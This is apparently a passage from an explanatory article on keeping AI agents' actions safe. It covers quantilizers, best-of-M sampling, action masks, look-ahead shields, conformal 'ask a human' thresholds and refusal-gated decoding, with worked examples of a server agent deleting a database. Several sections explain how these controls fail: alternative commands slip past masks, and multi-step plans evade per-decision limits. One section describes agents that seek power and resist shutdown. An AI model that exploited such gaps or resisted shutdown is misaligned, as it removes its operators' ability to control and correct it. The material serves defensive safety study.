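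Scoring helped very little without the later learning. In the cupboard task, the agent without scoring or later learning succeeded 44.5% of the time, scoring alone raised this to 45.2%, and the full method reached 60.2%. On a set of longer household tasks, the figures were 10.4%, 12.5% and 33.7%.

Further tests on the household tasks suggest that improving the critic mattered most. The agent completed 22.2% of the tasks when Hong and colleagues retrained only the critic, compared with 12.2% when they retrained only the model that proposes actions. The critic learned from actions that had gone wrong, which is acceptable in a simulation but would be less so on a live server.

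### When the score is wrong

Best-of-M favours candidates the critic overrates. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winning candidate's score is then too high by an average of 1.4 points with eight candidates and 2.5 points with 100. RLDX-1's critic guards against this by making two estimates and using the lower one, which helps only when the two don't share an error.

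A critic does no damage by overrating one of several equally good actions, but a critic that counted only free disk space would score deleting the database highest. The server agent would then delete it in 3% of cases with three candidates, 7.7% with eight and 63% with 100, compared with 1% under full sampling. With a good critic, extra candidates would instead make this agent safer.

### Quantilizers

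Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for agents whose goals leave out something important. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market. The agent may cause a market crash if its goal doesn't include avoiding one.

A quantilizer needs an estimate of each action's utility and a base distribution the operator trusts, such as how often careful people take each action. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps actions from the top until their base probabilities total q, a fraction the operator chooses. It then samples one of the kept actions in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action would take the total past q, the quantilizer counts only enough of its probability to reach q.

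Let b(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability. The remaining base probabilities sum to q, so renormalising divides each of them by q, and for every action

Q(a) ≤ b(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that the utility estimate leaves out, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ_a Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ_a b(a) h(a)

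The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the operator doesn't know which actions are harmful. If best-of-M draws its candidates from the base distribution, it raises each action's probability at most M-fold, so its expected harm is at most M times that of the base distribution.

For example, suppose a harmful action has a base probability of one in 10,000 and the highest estimated utility of all. An agent that maximises utility always takes it. The other two methods take it with these probabilities:

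| Quantilizer | Chance of the harmful action | Best-of-M | Chance of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.1% | M = 10 | 0.1% |
| q = 0.01 | 1% | M = 100 | 1.0% |
| q = 0.001 | 10% | M = 1,000 | 9.5% |
| q = 0.0001 | 100% | M = 10,000 | 63% |

Top-N truncation ranks actions by probability instead of utility. It would almost certainly remove a rare harmful action with high utility, while the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would raise that action's probability to 100 times its base value. If a harmful action instead has a base probability of 30% and a low utility, truncation keeps it and the quantilizer discards it.

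*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why Taylor's rule is the best possible if the operator knows nothing about the harm except its average under the base distribution. All the harm might come from a single action. A rule that makes that action t times as probable as it is under the base distribution would then have t times the base distribution's expected harm. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, a rule must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer gets the most utility within that limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows until no probability is left.

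Best-of-M gets slightly less utility than a quantilizer for the same guarantee. If utilities under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 95 and best-of-10 averages 91. But best-of-M needs only samples, whereas an exact quantilizer requires knowing where the top fraction q begins. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, calls best-of-M almost as good and also suggests drawing many candidates and picking at random from the best few, which is closer to an exact quantilizer. For q = 0.01, the software could draw 1,000 actions and pick one of the top ten at random. This gives the same limit on harm as best-of-100 but requires scoring ten times as many actions.

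The discussion also notes that developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise them for moving away from a base policy. This penalty usually applies to the average of ln(Q(a) / b(a)) over the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't limit the ratio for any single action. For the quantilizer with q = 0.01, that average is ln 100, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same average could take the harmful action in the example 57% of the time and otherwise follow the base distribution.

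### Choosing q

A smaller q gets more utility but weakens the limit on harm. If k is the base distribution's expected harm, the operator can count on at least

(average utility of the top fraction q) − k / q

Suppose again that utilities run evenly from 0 to 100, and that k is 0.5 in the same units:

| q | Average estimated utility | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
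| 1 (copying the base distribution) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1, but finding it requires knowing k, the average of a harm that the utility estimate leaves out. An operator who wrongly thought k was 0.005 would choose q = 0.01 and lose almost half of the guaranteed result. Carey notes that copying the base distribution is best when the utilities hardly differ, because a smaller q would add risk for almost no gain.

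*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) applies quantilisation to an agent that sometimes observes the wrong reward. The agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, instead of among a top fraction q. For example, a cleaning robot might observe a reward of at least 0.9 in 200 places, two of which show a perfect 1 only because of a faulty sensor. A maximiser would go to one of those two, while a robot choosing at random from the 200 would do so 1% of the time. If the threshold were 0.99 and only five places met it, including the faulty two, the chance would be 40%. The paper leaves open how an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns.

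### Where the trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base distribution. If the people it copies cause an average of £10 of damage per decision, the guarantee at q = 0.01 limits the quantilizer's average damage to £1,000 per decision. The probabilities of rare actions matter most, and they are the hardest to learn from records. If careful administrators delete a database once in a million decisions, but a network trained on their records puts the probability at one in 10,000, the quantilizer could delete it in up to 1% of decisions instead of up to 0.01%.

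These difficulties have kept the idea mostly theoretical. The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. In a discussion of an article by the research organisation Forethought, one of the article's writers calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-M avoids part of this problem because engineers can train a model to imitate people and then sample from it. But they would have to trust the model's rare actions, and most of today's agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so they no longer simply imitate people.

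A quantilizer can also discard actions whose benefits the utility estimate omits. Suppose administrators notice and repair a broken backup in 1% of cases, and each repair is worth 1,000 points that aren't in the estimate. A quantilizer might never make these repairs, and would then lose an average of 10 points per decision. The guarantee doesn't cover this loss, because it assumes that the hidden effects are never positive.

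Carey shows that the best approach depends on how large the hidden gains and losses could be. If both could be unlimited, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee. If the possible losses are limited but the possible gains are not, maximising utility may be better. Quantilizing suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, people's own behaviour already avoids the main dangers, and there are no large hidden benefits to lose. In 2019, Carey thought experiments were needed to show whether any important tasks meet these conditions.

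### Many decisions in a row

The limits of 1/q and M apply to one decision, and they multiply when harm requires several. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, such as turning off the backups, removing the alerts and deleting the database, and each step has a base probability of 1%. The base distribution completes all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the probability of each step to 10%, so it may complete all three once in 1,000 attempts, which is 1,000 times the base rate, compared with a limit of ten times for a single decision.

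With best-of-M, the limit also multiplies across turns. With four candidates at each of 41 turns, as in K2-Horizon's average run, a whole sequence can become up to 4⁴¹ times more probable, or about 5 followed by 24 zeros. A limit that large does not protect against a plan that unfolds over many turns.

An operator can restore the guarantee by treating the whole plan as one action. If the agent draws 100 complete plans from the base distribution and chooses one, the probability of any plan rises at most 100-fold, regardless of how many steps it has. But the critic then has much less influence over each step. To stay within the same 100-fold limit over 20 separate decisions, the agent could raise an action's probability by only about 26% each time. A plan written in advance also can't respond to what happens along the way, unless it includes instructions for each possibility or the operator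 can try each plan in a separate copy of the environment.

### Quantilizers and power-seeking

Many goals still favour keeping control when an agent quantilizes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of decision rule, including quantilizers, seek power for most of the goals they could be given. Seeking power here means moving towards situations that leave more outcomes within reach.

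For example, suppose an agent that lets people switch it off can reach only one outcome, while an agent that stays on can reach nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, a maximiser stays on for nine goals out of ten. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 and a uniform base distribution picks at random between the two highest-ranked outcomes. For eight goals out of ten, both of them require staying on. For the other two, it lets people switch it off half the time.

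Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes this kind of uniform base distribution, and an agent sampling from it would stay on 90% of the time. The limit on harm still holds, but it is useless here because it equals 1/q times 90%, which is more than 100%. A base distribution copied from people who nearly always comply with shutdown requests would give protection. If they resisted one request in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would resist at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal.

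## Removing forbidden actions and asking a human before acting

Truncation stops the server agent from deleting the customer database only because that command is improbable. An operator who knows in advance that the agent must never do this can forbid the command, whatever its probability. If nobody knows in advance which action will be right, the operator can have the agent ask a person before acting.

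### Masking a forbidden action

A mask marks each action as permitted or forbidden. Before applying the softmax, the software replaces the logit of every forbidden action with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so these actions get a probability of zero, however likely the policy had made them. When the software masks F, the other five probabilities sum to 0.99, and dividing each by 0.99 gives A 46.5%, B 30.3%, C 15.2%, D 6.1% and E 2.0%. Raising the temperature doesn't change F's probability of zero, because minus infinity divided by any positive number is still minus infinity.

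Rules that choose uniformly at random ignore the policy's probabilities, so the software has to apply the mask to their choices separately. Otherwise, the random steps of epsilon-greedy would still pick F one time in six. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes fixing this by drawing exploratory actions only from the permitted ones.

Programmers often use a large negative number instead of minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) calls the resulting probability "virtually zero", but how close it is to zero depends on the number. If a programmer replaced F's logit with −10, the agent would delete the database about once in two million decisions at T = 1 and once in 3,000 at T = 2. A value of minus one billion avoids the problem.

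The mask also has to allow at least one action. If it forbids all six and the software gives each the same large negative logit, the softmax makes them equally probable. The agent then deletes the database one time in six, far more often than it would without a mask. An operator can prevent this by always permitting a harmless action, such as doing nothing.

### Why the mask has to stay on after training

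Engineers often use masks during training too, so that the agent doesn't waste attempts on actions that make no sense. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes how the training updates then use the masked probabilities, so the mask affects what the agent learns.

However, the agent doesn't learn to avoid a masked action. In the simple update rule described earlier, the logit of an action the agent didn't choose changes in proportion to that action's probability. A masked action has zero probability, so its logit doesn't change. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore penalises a permitted action with poor results more than a forbidden one. If an engineer trained the server agent with F masked and then removed the mask, F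 could be at least as probable as it was before training.

### Replacing a forbidden action after the agent chooses

The software can check the agent's chosen action before executing it, instead of masking forbidden actions beforehand. This works even with a hosted model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. The result depends on what the software does when the agent chooses a forbidden action.

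Suppose a badly trained policy swaps the probabilities of A and F, so that deleting the database has 46% and compressing the logs has 1%. The agent then executes each command with these chances, in per cent:

| Method | A | B | C | D | E (do nothing) | F (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling, no filter | 1 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 46 |
| Mask F, then sample | 1.9 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0 |
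| Sample, and draw again after F | 1.9 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Sample, and replace F with E | 1 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 48 | 0 |
| Sample, and replace F with a random permitted command | 10.2 | 39.2 | 24.2 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Mask F, then choose greedily | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose greedily, and replace F with E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Masking and drawing again both keep the policy's relative preferences among the permitted commands. Replacing F with "do nothing" is more cautious, but a greedy agent would then never deal with the full disk. Doing nothing may also be dangerous in other settings, such as a moving car.

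The same choice arises with continuous commands. Suppose a robot's speed command averages 0.9 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is 1. About 16% of draws exceed the limit. If the software redraws these, the commands spread out below the limit. If it lowers them to the limit instead, the robot moves at exactly 1 metre per second about 16% of the time, which leaves no margin if somebody set the limit slightly too high.

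Gros and Zanon (2019) analyse both approaches in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*. Drawing again can be slow, because checking one command may require working out whether the robot could stay safe for many steps afterwards. They instead add the randomness to an optimisation problem whose solution always lies within the safe limits. Many solutions fall exactly on the boundary, so they add a term that pushes commands slightly inward, mainly to give training the smooth distribution it needs. The safe limits come from a model of the system's disturbances. Gros and Zanon note that if engineers estimate these disturbances from finite data, the probability of safety is below 100%.

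### Commands that no list can cover

A mask blocks only the actions the operator thought to list. Suppose the policy gives 90% to deleting the database and 5% to deleting the backups. Masking only the first raises the second to 50%, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. The policy still favors deletion, and an agent that samples from it will now delete the backups half the time.

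The server agent has six commands to choose from, but an agent that types into a terminal has a practically unlimited number. It can destroy a database by deleting it, overwriting it with an empty file, or writing a harmless-looking program that does either. A list of forbidden commands lets through everything its writer didn't think of. A list of permitted commands is safer because it blocks anything not on the list, but that includes some useful commands. It also gives little protection if a permitted command can run any program.

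Like truncation, masking single tokens can come too late, after the agent has already chosen the start of a command. Suppose an agent begins its command with "delete" 60% of the time and "archive" 40% of the time. After "delete", it names the database 90% of the time and temporary files 10% of the time. If the software masks the complete command to delete the database, the agent archives in 87% of cases and deletes temporary files in 13%. If it masks only the token "database", the agent still begins with "delete" 60% of the time and can then only name temporary files, so it deletes them in 60% of cases.

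For these reasons, checking a finished command is usually better than masking its tokens, and limiting what the command can do is better still. For example, an operator can run the agent under an account without permission to delete the database, so the computer blocks the deletion however the agent words the command. But permissions can't stop an agent from causing harm through a series of individually permitted actions.

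### Shields that look ahead

Some actions are dangerous only because they make harm unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a shield, a program that blocks an action if it could lead to a violation at any later time.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A filter that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could reach at most 99 in that second. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

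To build the shield, engineers write down the safety rules and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. The software treats these as a game in which the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows. It finds all the states from which the agent can follow the rules indefinitely, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in these states, so at least one safe action is always available. The water-tank game has 602 states, and the software built its shield in less than a second.

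A shield can work like a mask, giving the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards. If it checks afterwards, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on simulated tasks, including a car learning to drive around a block. The car with a shield learned faster and never crashed, while the car without one was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's performance did not change.

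Like a mask, the shield has to stay on after training. If it corrects the agent's unsafe choices and the agent gets the reward for the corrected action, training gives the agent no incentive to stop making those choices. Even if the agent gets a penalty instead, Alshiekh and colleagues say its final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside, though they argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the situation. In their construction, the game counts as won once the environment does something the model rules out, and the shield then permits every action. If the tank leaked faster than the modelled outflow, for example, the shield could stop protecting it. Web agents are harder to shield because nobody has a reliable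 model of how every website and person will respond.

### Safer random exploration

In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) used simpler rules that need no model of the future. Their safe epsilon-greedy algorithm draws its random actions only from those that pass a set of safety rules, such as "don't move up if a car is close and directly above". In the "full guidance" version, the algorithm also checks the action with the highest estimated value and replaces it with a random safe one if it breaks a rule. In the cliff-walking problem, a rule against stepping off the edge would let an agent explore along the shortest path without falling.

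Nikonova and colleagues compared the highest rewards that three agents reached in four Atari games:

| Game | Ordinary epsilon-greedy | Safe random actions only | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

The safe agents scored higher in every game, but Nikonova and colleagues chose games where an agent must stay safe to do well. In a game where a dangerous shortcut earned more reward, the rules could lower the score.

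The safe agents also died or collided less often during training, but they still did so sometimes. Their rules look only one step ahead, so in Ms. Pac-Man an agent can enter a corridor where ghosts will trap it several moves later. If no action passes the rules, the algorithm picks at random from all the actions. A shield with an accurate model would have kept the agent out of the corridor if a safe route existed.

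### Choosing only among controllers proven safe

Engineers can also design the set of available actions so that every action in it is safe. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, did this for a simulated drone with four rotors. Their agent chooses from a fixed set of controller settings instead of controlling the rotors directly. Each setting comes with a mathematical proof that it keeps the drone within safe limits, so the agent only has to learn which one works best at each moment.

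Tsai and colleagues tested four selection rules on the same menu, with 40 ten-second flights each:

| Selection rule | Average reward | Changes of setting per flight | Largest pitch angle | Unsafe flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° | 0 of 40 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° | 0 of 40 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° | 0 of 40 |
| Uniformly random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° | 0 of 40 |

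The selection rule clearly affected the reward but barely changed how far the drone tilted. The reward fell partly because there is a penalty for changing settings, and the random agent changed them at almost every one of its 1,000 steps.

The flights alone are weak evidence of safety. With 95% confidence, 40 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, so a drone that fails on one flight in 20 could still have passed. The argument for a much lower rate depends on the proof.

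But the proof covers only a drone that keeps one setting throughout. It uses a different measure of deviation from the planned path for each setting, so each setting has its own safe region. When the agent changes settings, the drone may be inside the old region but outside the new one. Rapid switching between controllers that are each stable can also make a system unstable. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the drone stays safe whatever sequence of settings the agent chooses, but this would require a further proof, for example one that uses the same measure for all the settings. The 40 simulated flights are the main evidence of safety for an agent that switches 987 times in ten seconds. A real drone could also break the proof's assumptions, for instance if a motor failed.

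### Asking a human when several actions are plausible

If the right action depends on something the agent doesn't know, no list of forbidden actions will help. The agent can instead ask a person unless its top action has a high probability, such as at least 90%. With that threshold, the server agent would ask in its usual situation, where A has 46%, and act in the clearer one, where A has 97%. But an action with a probability of 90% may be right much less than 90% of the time, so the operator doesn't know how many mistakes to expect.

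In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set the threshold from data instead. In their method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps for a robot, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five answer letters are used as scores, so a step isn't penalised just because its description is long.

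The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose engineers collect 99 example situations, have people mark the right option in each, and sort the model's scores for the right options from highest to lowest. To allow for 10% failures, they use the 90th score as the threshold, which might be 0.12. A new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in this order. Its right option therefore has a score of at least 0.12 in at least 90% of cases. In general, with N examples and a permitted failure rate ε, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where

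k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

The software keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. With a threshold of 0.12, the server agent would ask its operator to choose between A, B and C in the usual situation and execute A in the clearer one. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but with a worse model, more options reach the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often.

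For tasks with several steps, a guarantee for each step isn't enough, because the chances of failure add up. Ren and colleagues therefore represent each example task by the lowest score among its correct steps, so that the resulting threshold covers the whole task.

They tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences and handled objects in an office kitchen:

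| Task | Method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | Never asks | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | In 58% of steps |
| Kitchen | Never asks | None | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of tasks |

Asking greatly improved the results, but the robot needed help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. Many instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often. Ren and colleagues also tried the cutoff used in nucleus sampling. When they adjusted its probability level to give the same rate of correct plans in simulation, the kitchen robot asked for help in 81% of tasks instead of 67%.

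The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than its target because the guarantee covers the plan but not whether the arm carries it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the person answers correctly, and that new situations resemble the examples. Even if all of this holds, the guarantee is an average over instructions, so if 5% of them involve a dangerous object, a robot with a 15% failure rate could get all of those wrong and still meet its target.

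Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires many labeled examples. With N examples, the method can't guarantee a rate below 1/(N + 1) unless the robot keeps every option and therefore always asks. For a rate of one in 10,000, engineers would need at least 9,999 examples. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, so labeling 9,999 at the same pace would take over 37 hours.

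An agent that asks only when it is uncertain also won't ask when it is confidently wrong. If the only option above the threshold is to put a metal bowl in the microwave, the robot does it without asking. An operator can require approval for particular actions no matter how confident the agent is, but must then list those actions, which is as hard as writing a mask.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

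A language model's refusal of a request can also serve as a warning. Higher temperatures make refusals less consistent, which is a problem for developers who want varied text. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking what the model would do under greedy choice before sampling.

The software generates an answer greedily, one token at a time, and compares the text so far with a list of typical refusal openings. An answer that starts with "I" could still become "I cannot help", so the software continues. Once the text no longer matches any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text still matches when the answer ends, the user gets the greedy refusal. Requests that pass the check get the same distribution of answers as under ordinary sampling.

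Howard and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models with 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. At T = 2, ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the models' greedy refusals, and the new method preserved 98.3%. For requests the model didn't refuse, the typical response time rose by only 2.2% to 4.3%, because the software usually needs only a few tokens to rule out a refusal. Generating the full greedy answer first would nearly double the response time.

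The benefit is larger when users can try again. Howard and colleagues sampled ten answers to each request that a model refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these requests got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. With the greedy check, between 1.5% and 11.9% did. Apart from rounding differences, the greedy check gives the same result every time, so repeating a request it has caught doesn't help the user.

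Most of the remaining failures begin with wording that isn't on the list. For Qwen2.5 7B, the check missed 20% of greedy refusals, although the model still refused in about four-fifths of those cases when the software sampled an answer. Howard and colleagues also tested separate programs that screen prompts for harmful content. Two preserved about as many refusals but sent many more acceptable requests to greedy choice, which removed the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide.

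The method offers no formal guarantee, and it adds no protection when the greedy answer is harmful. The experiments used single answers of at most 128 tokens, not agents with tools. An agent that accepts a reasonable request and 30 steps later decides to delete a database may never write anything that looks like a refusal, and the check would then let the command through.
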